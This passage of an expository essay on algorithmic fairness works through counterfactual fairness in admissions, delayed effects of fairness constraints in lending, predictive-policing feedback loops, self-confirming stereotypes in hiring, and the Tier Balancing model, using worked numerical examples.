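Everyone therefore has the same probability of admission, whatever their group or score. The college has places for half the applicants, so this probability can be at most 0.5, and a college that wants to fill its places will set it to 0.5. The same argument works for any finite number of scores, and an appendix extends it to continuous scores.

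The conclusion would hold with percentages other than 70 and 30, as long as an applicant with any given score could have had any other score as a member of the other group. The college may still use a recorded feature that group membership does not affect. In the paper's example, a college that knows applicants' ages could admit them by age but would still have to ignore their test scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues report the same lottery for path-specific fairness when the only forbidden path runs from race through opportunities to the test score, but this result depends on how one reads the criterion. Under their definition, the counterfactual changes the applicant's score but not the group the college sees. The averaging argument then applies within each group, so everyone in a group must have the same chance of admission, but that chance may differ between the two groups. Their proof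 changes the recorded group along with the score, which produces a single lottery for everyone.

### An exception that nearly applies

The paper gives an exception to the lottery result. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college can satisfy the criterion by setting the two groups' cutoffs that many points apart. The entrance test discussed earlier is an example, because every applicant from group 1 loses exactly 10 points. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways.

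Counterfactual fairness leads to the greatest losses of any criterion in the simulation, but deleting one term from the model's score equation would let an undominated policy satisfy it. According to the model, an applicant from group 1 would have scored 9 + E + M points more as a member of group 0. This shift varies between applicants only because the score equation contains the product E × M. Without that product, everyone's shift would be exactly 8 points. The college could then set cutoffs 8 points apart and admit half of each group. This policy would be counterfactually fair, and no other policy would dominate it.

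Even with the product included, the equations imply a correlation of about 0.994 between the scores an applicant would get in the two groups. Suppose scores are roughly normal and the college admits the top half of each group by score. Then only 3 to 4 percent of applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group, and all of them have scores fairly close to a cutoff. About 77 percent of the admitted students would graduate, compared with about 62 percent under the lottery. Both policies admit the same number of applicants from group 1.

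*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives a more general example. A student's grade is their ability plus a fixed bias for their group plus noise, and the noise would be somewhat different if they belonged to the other group. If the correlation between the two noise terms is even slightly less than perfect, counterfactual fairness forbids the college to use grades at all. Such an abrupt change makes the criterion a poor design rule, since nobody could tell from data whether the correlation is 0.999 or 1.

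The abruptness also limits what the lottery result proves about practice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018), a broader critique since expanded to include these theorems, says that the spirit of the argument also applies to approximate constraints. The simulation suggests that it does not apply to the lottery. If the college allowed an applicant's chance of admission to differ by up to 5 percentage points between the actual and counterfactual group, the chance could rise gradually over about a dozen points on the test. Applicants well above that range would all be admitted, and those well below it would all be rejected.

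The lottery also depends on requiring equality separately for every combination of group and score. If the college required it only on average across all applicants, admitting the top half of each group would satisfy the criterion exactly. But, as Kusner and colleagues pointed out, an average can conceal harm to some people when others are favoured. Theorem 1 still applies to versions between these two that compare at least two categories of applicants.

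### Predictions, decisions and other utilities

Silva does not discuss this paper but answers similar criticism by separating predictions from decisions. On this view, counterfactual fairness determines which information a prediction may use, and anyone who expects it to deliver Pareto optimality by itself has "seriously misunderstood it". A college could make a counterfactually fair prediction of first-year grades, then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from certain backgrounds, when deciding whom to admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues constrain the decision itself, so their theorems need not apply to a college that works this way.

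However, Silva's distinction protects only part of the method. In the entrance test, an applicant's group and score determine the background factor U exactly. In the admissions model they don't, because several unobserved factors affect one score. The college can estimate those factors, but only from group and score. By the argument of Theorem 2, a prediction based on that estimate can satisfy the exact criterion only if the prediction is the same for everyone.

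The dominance results also depend on which decision makers are considered. Theorem 1 requires that they all rank the applicants within each group in the same order and disagree only about how to trade one group off against the other. The college's utility gives full credit for a student who would have graduated anyway, but a reasonable person might care instead about how much admission improves an applicant's chance of graduating. In the model, admission raises that chance by 12 percentage points for an applicant with M = 0 and by only 3 points for one with M = 3, so this person might prefer the weaker applicant. The theorem does not show that they would reject the constrained policies.

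### Is fairness an outcome or a constraint?

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that a college should choose the policy with the best expected consequences and include its concern for diversity in the utility function. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend the same consequentialist view at greater length. They contrast admissions, where people disagree about how to balance competing aims, with diabetes screening, where a health service could in principle test everybody and people agree more about what makes a policy good.

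Someone who regards fairness as a constraint can accept every theorem and still reject this conclusion. A court that excludes illegally obtained evidence will sometimes let a guilty person go, but few people think this alone makes the rule wrong. Similarly, someone may think a college owes each applicant a decision that does not depend on their race, even if the resulting class has fewer graduates and less diversity. The paper's utilities can't represent this view, because each one adds up the value of the admitted students and doesn't depend on how the policy treats one applicant compared with another.

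The lottery is harder for this person to accept because it raises a question of fairness, in addition to the question of what the college gives up. An applicant who has prepared well may feel wronged by a college that ignores preparation. Many people who want race to make no difference to admission also think preparation should count, and this college can't satisfy both under exact counterfactual fairness. They have good reason to look for a different constraint, such as approximate counterfactual fairness, while still treating fairness as a constraint.

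### Alternatives to the constraints

Jørgensen and colleagues move the fairness requirement into the utility function. An analyst first picks "essential" features, which would be legitimate to use even if they were closely correlated with the protected attribute. The utility function is unfair if someone who knew these features could achieve higher utility by also knowing the protected attribute. The analyst changes the utility function until knowing the protected attribute no longer helps, then chooses the best policy under the new function.

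In their own simulation of 100,000 applicants, a mathematics department sees each applicant's group, test score and résumé score, and admits half of them. They treat the test score as essential. At a given score, minority applicants graduate less often, so knowing an applicant's group would help the department. A bonus equivalent to 7 percentage points of graduation probability removes this incentive:

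| | Original utility | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The department has 97 fewer graduates and admits 2,057 more minority students. Nilforoshan and colleagues call λ an arbitrary constant, and this method gives a way to set it. But the department still has to make a moral choice when it decides which features are essential. If it treats graduation as essential, the original utility is already fair and there is no bonus. Jørgensen and colleagues say that such choices rest on domain knowledge and ethical intuition.

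*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) returns to the original admissions model with a criterion called "no-worse-off", which compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what it would be if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies satisfy this criterion, so the college can still choose how much weight to give diversity. However, the baseline includes the disadvantages applicants already have. The criterion can therefore show that a college has not widened a gap, but it gives the college no reason to narrow one.

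Another approach requires both decisions and outcomes to be fair. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which a policy can achieve both in the counterfactual sense, which compares a person as a member of one group with the same person as a member of the other. Whichever version of the person would do better under one decision must do no better under the other decision. The admissions model doesn't meet this condition, because applicants would be better prepared as members of group 0 and so more likely to graduate whether or not the college admits them. If the college treats both versions of an applicant alike, their chances of graduating will still differ.

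### A single year of applicants

The admissions model can't support one objection to working against the data generating process, which is that a causal constraint on today's predictions may have harmful effects later. The only consequence of admission that it simulates is a higher chance of graduating. It leaves out what happens after graduation, such as graduates earning more, moving to a better school district or raising a child who applies to the college. Nilforoshan and colleagues also leave out any effect that the make-up of a class might have on its members' chances of graduating.

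The loss in the model is therefore a loss to this year's class. The model has no equation for how much a degree improves the opportunities of a graduate's children. If it included a second generation, the lottery might look worse, because it produces fewer graduates to pass on their advantages. Depending on the size of that effect, the lottery might also look better than a policy that admits fewer students from group 1.

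## How decisions change the population they are made about

To follow the effects of decisions beyond one cohort of applicants, an analyst needs a transition rule, which specifies how a person's or group's condition at the next step depends on their present condition and the decision. The rule adds arrows to the causal graph from variables at one step to variables at the next, including those out of D that the first lending example lacked.

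### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a simple transition rule for credit scores. If the bank lends and the borrower repays, the borrower's score rises by 75 points. If the borrower defaults, it falls by 150. If the bank refuses the loan, the score stays the same. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change from getting a loan is

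75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero when p is two thirds. Now suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Counting the profit on a repaid loan as 1, it expects to earn p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so it breaks even at p = 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
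| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | −82.5 |

Loans to people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 0.8 lose the bank money but raise the borrowers' credit scores on average. A bank that cares only about profit refuses these people, so extra lending could help them. Below two thirds, further loans lose the bank money and also lower scores on average. Even when the average rises, some borrowers' scores fall. Of ten borrowers with a 0.7 chance of repaying, about seven gain 75 points and three lose 150.

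A parity constraint pushes the bank to lend more to the disadvantaged group, but nothing in the constraint tells it to stop at two thirds. A made-up population shows how it can overshoot. In group 0, 80 percent of applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 20 percent have a 0.3 chance. In group 1, 20 percent have a 0.9 chance, 20 percent a 0.7 chance, 30 percent a 0.5 chance and 30 percent a 0.3 chance. Under demographic parity, the most profitable approval rate depends on how many of the applicants belong to group 1:

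| Bank's rule | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Average score change, group 0 | Average score change, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 20% | +42 | +10.5 |
| Parity; group 1 is 30% of applicants | 40% | 40% | +21 | +12 |
| Parity; group 1 is 20% | 70% | 70% | +36.8 | +0.8 |
| Parity; group 1 is 10% | 80% | 80% | +42 | −7.5 |

When group 1 is small, bad loans to its members cost the bank less than turning away profitable borrowers in group 0. The bank therefore keeps lending to group 0 as before and lends far too much to group 1. The average score in group 1 falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. In the row above, the average rises but by less than it would without the constraint, which they call relative harm. They prove that parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement or to either kind of harm.

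Equality of opportunity does somewhat better than parity in this population. If group 1 makes up 10 percent of applicants, the bank approves 70 percent of the group, and the group's average score rises by 0.8 points instead of falling as it does under parity. But Liu and colleagues found settings in which parity does better, so neither criterion is generally safer. Equality of opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit, if there is a lot of inequality within that group.

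Without a constraint, the bank never lowers a group's average score, because it requires a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to benefit. Liu and colleagues assume this requirement throughout, but it can fail when credit is expensive. If a defaulter returns nothing, a lender that charges 60 percent interest breaks even at a 62.5 percent chance of repayment, which is below the two thirds a borrower needs to benefit. The lender would profit from some borrowers whose scores it could expect to fall.

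Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the parity constraint and maximizing the average score of the disadvantaged group directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the made-up population, this means lending to the 40 percent of group 1 with a chance of at least 0.7 and keeping the rule for group 0 unchanged. Group 1 gains 12 points, the same as in the best case under parity, and group 0 still gains 42.

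To do this, the bank has to know how a loan changes a borrower's score, but not how race or gender affects employment, schooling and everything else in the graph. Liu and colleagues see this as a weaker requirement than the one counterfactual fairness imposes. The bank needs to know one mechanism instead of many, but it has few records of how loans affect the people it has been refusing. A borrower's underlying circumstances, which *Tier Balancing* models, may also change by more or less than the score does.

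Errors in predicting repayment also affect the comparison. If the bank systematically underestimates the scores of group 1, it lends that group too little, with or without a constraint. A parity rule can then increase lending to the group by more before it starts to do harm.

### What the credit score data can show

Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve published in a report to Congress in 2007. The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, and set their shares of the population at 18 and 82 percent.

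When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. Equality of opportunity and unconstrained lending did not, and their effects on scores were similar. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank broke even only on loans with a 91 percent chance of repayment. It then lent so cautiously that no criterion led to harmful lending, and the constraints had more room to help.

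These results combine real scores and repayment rates with an invented transition rule. Liu and colleagues chose the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 rather than measuring them, and the conclusion depends on these values. If a repaid loan raised a score by only 37.5 points, the expected change would be zero at a repayment probability of 0.8, where the bank breaks even, so any loan the bank expected to lose money on would also lower the borrower's expected score. If it raised a score by 150 points, loans would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that parity can backfire with realistic score distributions, but it doesn't show whether parity would have backfired in the United States in 2003.

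### When a fairer rule also suits the lender

A bank that lowers its cutoff for group 1 gives up some profit today. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when it would get the money back from the same applicants later. They give the lender a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1 and find the cutoffs that minimize

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

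on the present population. Then they let the scores change and apply the same cutoffs again, so that each rule faces the population it has produced. A low weight is a poor choice if some higher weight now does at least as well for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

Their main result uses a Rawlsian measure of unfairness, the rejection rate of the group that fares worse. If accepting applicants from that group who are exactly at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a condition that costs the lender less than the condition they would be in after a refusal, then every sufficiently small fairness weight, including zero, is a poor choice.

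For example, a bank that breaks even on applicants with a 0.8 chance of repaying expects to lose 0.05 on a loan to an applicant with a 0.79 chance. Suppose that repaying would raise the applicant's chance to 0.88, at which the bank expects to earn 0.4 on a second loan, and that the bank would not lend again after a default. When it makes the first loan, the bank can then expect to earn 0.79 × 0.4, or about 0.32, from the second. If it refused the first loan, it would refuse the second too and earn nothing. The expected loss on the first loan is small when the applicant is just below the break-even point, so the later gain can outweigh it.

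Valdrighi and colleagues judge the rules only on the later population, so the losses in the first round don't count. This omission matters little for an applicant at 0.79 but more as the cutoff falls, and a lender would want to add up the results of both rounds before adopting a much lower cutoff.

If unfairness instead means the difference between the two groups' rejection rates, the lender can also reduce it by refusing more people in the advantaged group. The result then also requires that the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group exceed its loss on the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not end up with the lower rejection rate.

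Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same credit score data, with a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. They tried three values for the gain from repaying:

| Gain from repaying | Fairness weights that are poor choices | Cutoff for Black applicants at the end of that range |
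|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | below 0.27 | about 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants did not change. When Valdrighi and colleagues used the difference in rejection rates instead, with a gain of 75 points, the lender raised the cutoff for white applicants from around 600 to as much as 700. White applicants are the large majority, and the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants. Its later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. Whether the lender recovers the cost of fairness therefore depends partly on whether it achieves fairness by accepting more people or by rejecting more.

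"Fairer" in these results means fewer rejections, which does not necessarily mean better finances for the people accepted. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the condition at the break-even point holds whenever repayment raises a score at all. The harm that a default does to the borrower doesn't affect this condition, because the lender can refuse that person next time at no cost to itself.

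Valdrighi and colleagues give a starker warning that a lender that measures its success by accuracy can improve its later accuracy by lending to people who will probably default. Such a lender counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Suppose an applicant has a 45 percent chance of repaying, and a default would reduce it to 10 percent. If the lender refuses them now and again later, the later refusal has a 45 percent chance of being an error. If it accepts them now, they will probably default, and it can then refuse them with much more confidence. Assuming that it would lend again to someone who repaid, its chance of a later error falls to 30 percent. But the first loan also lowers the applicant's chance of repaying, on average, from 45 to 26 percent.

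When scores could only fall in their simulation, the average qualifications of Black applicants again declined and the lender's accuracy improved as the fairness weight rose from zero. A lender that counted only its profits and losses on actual loans saw no such improvement. Anyone who wants to show that a fairer rule benefits everybody should therefore report the effects on applicants separately.

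### Performative prediction

In the examples above, each lending rule produces its own population of returning applicants. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes such situations in general. Let θ stand for a model or decision rule and D(θ) for the distribution of people that results from using it. Ordinary machine learning chooses θ to minimize the expected loss on a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the loss to minimize is

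E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

so a change in θ alters both the decisions and the people they apply to. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, treats the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues studied as one case of this.

A rule is *stable* if it is the best rule for the population it has produced. An institution that keeps retraining its model on new data has no reason to change a stable rule. But another rule might have produced a better population, and the data collected under the stable rule may not show this.

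### Lending over many rounds

Lending to a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying costs the bank money in the first round, but repeated loans might turn the same person into a profitable customer. Jabbari and Wang (2026) study this in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* by extending the model of Liu and colleagues. They call a policy fair if it leaves the gap between the two groups' average scores below a chosen limit. The price of fairness is the share of its maximum profit that the bank must give up to meet this limit.

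In a single round, the price can be close to 100 percent even if the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, it can become small, because the lender keeps lending to everyone whose score it expects to rise, including people on whom it currently loses money. Their scores drift upward until most reach the maximum, where the lender earns the most it can. The early losses then become small compared with the later profits.

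However, the theorem for ordinary repeated lending needs strong assumptions. Everyone whose score the lender expects to rise must have only a very small chance of defaulting. In the example, where repaying raises a score by 75 and defaulting lowers it by 150, such a person can have up to a one-in-three chance of defaulting, so the theorem does not apply. It is also of little use to people whose scores the lender expects to fall, because the lender never accepts them.

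Jabbari and Wang found similar results in a simulation that relaxed some of the assumptions. They simulated a million people over 100 rounds, and the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit. This suggests that a one-round model can overstate the cost of helping a disadvantaged group. How much depends on whether a few early defaults can permanently prevent people from borrowing from the lender.

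### Patrols that follow their own records

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur from records of past crimes. Officers find crimes where the software sends them, and these crimes enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls. The model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B.

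1. Each day, draw a ball at random and put it back. A red ball sends the officer to A and a black one to B.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of A's share of crime. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each neighbourhood's real share of crime.

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The police may keep sending 90 percent of their patrols to A indefinitely without finding out that B has just as much crime.

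If the crime rates differ, all the patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to neighbourhood A and 11 percent of visits to neighbourhood B. In the long run, A gets no patrols, although it has nearly half the crime.

With rates this close, though, the urn approaches this limit extremely slowly. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11, so the number of black balls would have to grow by a factor of about 30 billion to turn an even split into nine patrols in ten. If the rates were 10 and 20 percent, the factor would be only about 80. For neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, the records the police start with are a greater practical danger than this limit.

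Data from Oakland show how misleading police records can be. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in one area and 7 in another, whereas estimates from public health data put drug use at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols were assigned in proportion to estimated drug use, the first area would get 61 percent of them. In a simulation using an urn model that gradually discarded old records, that area got practically all the patrols.

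Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, since people call the police from places where no officer is on patrol. Suppose the true rates are 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and reported and discovered crimes count equally in the urn. A then ends up with about 27 percent of the patrols instead of its correct share of a third, so the error is smaller but remains.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the police spend 90 percent of their time in A and 10 percent in B, the software should ignore 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. New records then arrive from A in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × the crime rate in A, and from B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9 × the crime rate in B. The patrol shares cancel, so the urn converges to the ratio of the crime rates. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct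 shares for both the urn and PredPol, a commercial system, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The police only have to filter the software's inputs, so they don't need access to its inner workings.

The correction works because patrols in this model change only what the police know about the neighbourhoods, and the police can undo this by reweighting the records. A bank that has pushed borrowers into default can't repair their finances by reweighting its data. The correction also assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the real crime rates. If people in one neighbourhood distrust the police and rarely call them, the filtered records will still be wrong.

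### A comparison in Baltimore

The urn model shows that predictive policing can reinforce itself, but not whether it is worse than what the police would otherwise do. The usual alternative is hot spots policing, in which police map recent crimes and patrol the areas where they are most concentrated. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using crime records from Baltimore.

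They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported crimes. The crimes that officers discovered each day, and any that residents reported, became data for the next day's patrols. For predictive policing they used PredPol, and for hot spots policing they used maps of crime density based on either the past month or a longer history.

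PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-history map. PredPol was better on average over 300 days but worsened faster in most settings, so a longer simulation might rank the methods differently.

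The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The bias also did not grow steadily, as it does in the urn. Patrols followed new crimes and reports elsewhere, so a gap could shrink before growing again. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run such a simulation on their own records before adopting a system.

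The study treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, a serious limitation that its authors acknowledge. If the police had already been looking for crime mainly in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would treat the resulting pattern as the true distribution of crime and measure patrols against it. The study also assumes that patrols do not deter crime, so this model too has a feedback loop only in the records, not in the neighbourhoods.

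### Beliefs that confirm themselves

People respond to the decisions they expect, and their response can make an employer's prejudice come true. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993) model this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, where workers decide whether to acquire a qualification before they apply for a job. Employers can't observe the qualification directly, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their beliefs about the worker's group.

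This version uses made-up numbers. In both groups, training costs are spread evenly from almost nothing to as much as the job is worth. A trained worker passes the test 40 percent of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An untrained worker fails 80 percent of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. The employer loses four times as much by hiring an untrained worker as it gains by hiring a trained one, so it hires only people who are at least 80 percent likely to be trained.

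Suppose employers believe that 80 percent of group 0 are trained. A member of group 0 with an unclear result then has a 92 percent chance of being trained, so employers hire them. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20 to 100 percent. That increase is worth the cost of training for 80 percent of workers, so 80 percent train, as employers believed.

Suppose employers believe that only 40 percent of group 1 are trained. An unclear result now means a 67 percent chance that the person is trained, and employers reject them. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 0 to 40 percent, so 40 percent train. The employers' belief is again correct, although the two groups differ only in what employers believe about them. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In the language of performative prediction, both hiring rules are stable, and no amount of accurate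 data on group 1 would change an employer's mind.

In the example, employers hire 84 percent of group 0 and 16 percent of group 1. A government might respond by requiring equal hiring rates. Coate and Loury showed that this requirement may end the stereotype or preserve it, and both outcomes are possible here.

If group 1 makes up 30 percent of applicants, it is not worthwhile for the employer to hire people who failed the test. It lowers its hiring rate to 52 percent in both groups, which is just enough to hire everyone in group 1 who did not fail. Members of group 1 now have as much reason to train as members of group 0 used to have, and 80 percent of the group's next cohort train. Members of group 0 train less for a while, because the employer is turning away many of those with unclear results. After several rounds, the share who train approaches 80 percent in both groups, and the employer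 would treat them alike even if it were not required to.

If group 1 makes up only 10 percent of applicants, the employer prefers to keep hiring 84 percent of group 0. To match this rate in group 1, it must hire everyone who did not fail the test and two thirds of those who did. An untrained member of group 1 now gets the job 73 percent of the time, so members of the group have little reason to train. The trained share falls from 40 to 27 percent, then to 22, and settles at 20. The hiring rates are now equal, but employers have better grounds than before for thinking that few members of group 1 are trained. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

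Forbidding the employer to use group membership would work better in this second case. With so few applicants from group 1, an applicant with an unclear result has a 90 percent chance of having trained, averaged across the whole pool. So the employer would hire everyone who did not fail, and 80 percent of group 1 would train. This works only if the test means the same thing for both groups and group 1 is small enough. If group 1 made up more than about 57 percent of applicants, the employer would reject everyone with an unclear result.

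Other hiring models are more favourable to parity. Liu and colleagues describe one by Hu and Chen (2018), in which a parity requirement in a temporary labour market leads to equality in the permanent one. The models differ on how workers respond to the requirement, which is an empirical question about the transition rule.

### One constraint, two transition rules

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) studied how demographic parity and equality of opportunity affect the share of each group that is qualified. According to the survey by Tang and colleagues, Zhang and Tu's team found that the same constraint can improve or worsen fairness over time, depending on how qualifications evolve.

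A simple constructed example isolates the reason. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, and let a be the share that an institution approves. In each round,

next q = 0.6q + b + e × a

where b covers everything outside the institution's control, such as schooling and family wealth, and is 0.12 higher for group 0. The number e is the effect of approval. If approval gives people experience or money that they use to improve their position, e is positive, say 0.2. If it saddles them with debt or removes their reason to keep studying, e is negative, say −0.2.

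Without a constraint, the institution approves 70 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1. Under parity, it approves 60 percent of each. Suppose it keeps to these rates and the shares settle down:

| Effect of approval | Qualified without a constraint (group 0, group 1) | Gap | Qualified under parity (group 0, group 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (b = 0.20 and 0.08) | 85%, 35% | 50 points | 80%, 50% | 30 points |
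| Harms (b = 0.40 and 0.28) | 65%, 55% | 10 points | 70%, 40% | 30 points |

Parity narrows the gap by 20 points when approval helps people and widens it by 20 points when approval harms them. In both cases, 30 points remain because of b, which the institution can't change. An auditor who looked only at one year's approval rates could not tell the two cases apart.

The two rows also differ in whether equal approval helps or harms the people approved. An institution that offers something harmful satisfies demographic parity if it approves both groups at the same rate, but group 1 would have been better off with fewer approvals. The sign of e is therefore the first thing to find out about a proposed constraint. It can vary from person to person, as it did between borrowers with more and less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

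Researchers have studied many other transition rules, and in some, decisions change who is in a group as well as how its members fare. Customers may leave a service that treats them badly, leaving it with less and less data on people like them. Tang and colleagues describe a model of social mobility in which a society can offer opportunities to only a fixed share of its members. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged group, and their children are born into it. The gap between the two groups' success rates could persist while the disadvantaged group shrank, and someone who tracked only the gap would miss the improvement.

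## A fairness goal for the hidden causes of outcomes

Most of the transition rules in the previous section track something an institution can record, such as a credit score. Two applicants with the same score may still differ in savings, job security and family support, and these also affect whether they repay. Tang and colleagues point out in their survey that datasets often lack such conditions, even though current decisions affect future data through them. Their example of working with the data generating process is their paper *Tier Balancing*, which sets a fairness goal for the hidden condition itself.

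### Two rounds of lending

A person's tier, written H, is their underlying socio-economic status. It is a number above 0 and no higher than 1, and it doubles as their chance of repaying a loan. The causal graph covers one round of lending and the start of the next:

1. The tier determines how likely the person is to repay (Y).
2. The tier and the protected attribute A affect the recorded features, such as income. Some features respond to only one of the two.
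3. The bank makes its decision D from the features and A. It trains its rule on past repayments and may change the rule between rounds.
4. The tier, the decision and whether the person would repay together determine the tier in the next round.

The graph has separate variables for true and observed repayment, and only the true one affects the next tier. A refused applicant's next tier therefore depends on whether they would have repaid a loan they never received. Tang and colleagues justify this by assuming that true repayment reflects what the person is like, whether or not anyone observes it. The same people apply in every round, and nobody changes group.

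The goal concerns the tiers after K rounds of decisions. Starting from round T, a sequence of K decision rules satisfies *K-step Tier Balancing* if

H_{T+K} ⊥ A_{T+K}

The symbol ⊥ means statistical independence, so the tiers must have the same distribution in both groups. This applies demographic parity to people's circumstances instead of the bank's decisions. The goal does not directly limit the decisions, so the bank could treat the groups very differently while working toward it.

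### How a decision changes a tier

The model's transition rule multiplies each tier by a factor and caps the result at 1:

H_{t+1} = min{1, H_t × [1 + α_D(2D_t − 1) + α_Y(2Y_t − 1)]}

The term 2D_t − 1 is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, and 2Y_t − 1 works the same way for repayment. The decision weight α_D and the repayment weight α_Y can each be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2. With a decision weight of 0.2 and a repayment weight of 0.1, the factors are:

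| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Refused | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In the *Tier Balancing* model, an applicant who gets a loan and defaults ends up 10 percent better off. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the same applicant would lose 150 points from their credit score. Whatever weights are chosen, *Tier Balancing* assumes that nobody is worse off with a loan than without one. This assumption matters because the previous section found that a parity rule can narrow or widen a gap depending on whether approval helps people.

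The factors also show that, once the two groups' tiers are equal, keeping them balanced requires the bank to approve people with the same tier at the same rate in both groups. Tang and colleagues argue that demographic parity in the decisions is enough, but equal approval rates can still unbalance the tiers. Suppose half of each group has a tier of 0.4 and half has a tier of 0.6. If the bank approves the higher-tier half of group 0 and the lower-tier half of group 1, the approval rates match, but the tiers in group 0 spread apart while those in group 1 converge.

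### Why one round is not enough

The first theorem concerns a population whose tiers are unbalanced and in which both repayment and approval depend on group membership. One round of decisions can balance the tiers only in special cases:

- For each person, the tier they have and the tier they would have had in the other group stand in exactly the ratio that one round of decisions can cancel.
- The bank approves everyone, repayment follows group lines exactly, and every tier is high enough to reach the cap of 1. This requires a decision weight larger than the repayment weight.
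- Everyone would repay, the bank approves only one of the groups, and every tier reaches the cap. This requires a repayment weight larger than the decision weight.

In an example of the first case, the tier is 0.4 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0, the decision weight is 0.2, and the repayment weight is zero. Approval in group 1 raises the first tier to 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and refusal in group 0 lowers the second to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. But the same decisions turn tiers of 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.60 and 0.48, which overshoots equality. When tiers vary continuously, the chance that everybody has exactly the ratio needed to make the two tiers equal is zero.

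Since exact balance cannot be achieved in one round, Tang and colleagues ask whether a round brings the population closer to it. They take the size of the difference between each person's tier and the tier that person would have had in the other group, and average it over the population. If the average falls from one round to the next, the decisions have moved the population closer to balance.

This measure is stricter than the goal. Suppose half the population would have had higher tiers in the other group and half would have had lower ones, by the same amounts. The two groups could then have identical distributions of tiers, which satisfies Tier Balancing, even though the average size of the individual differences is large. The measure also depends on how a person's tier relates to the one they would have had in the other group, and no dataset contains both. Silva raised the same problem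 about counterfactual fairness and the entrance test.

### A perfect predictor

Take an applicant from group 1 with a tier of 0.4, who would have had 0.6 as a member of group 0. Suppose they would repay only as a member of group 0. A bank that predicts repayment perfectly refuses them, and would have approved them in the other group. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1, their two possible tiers become

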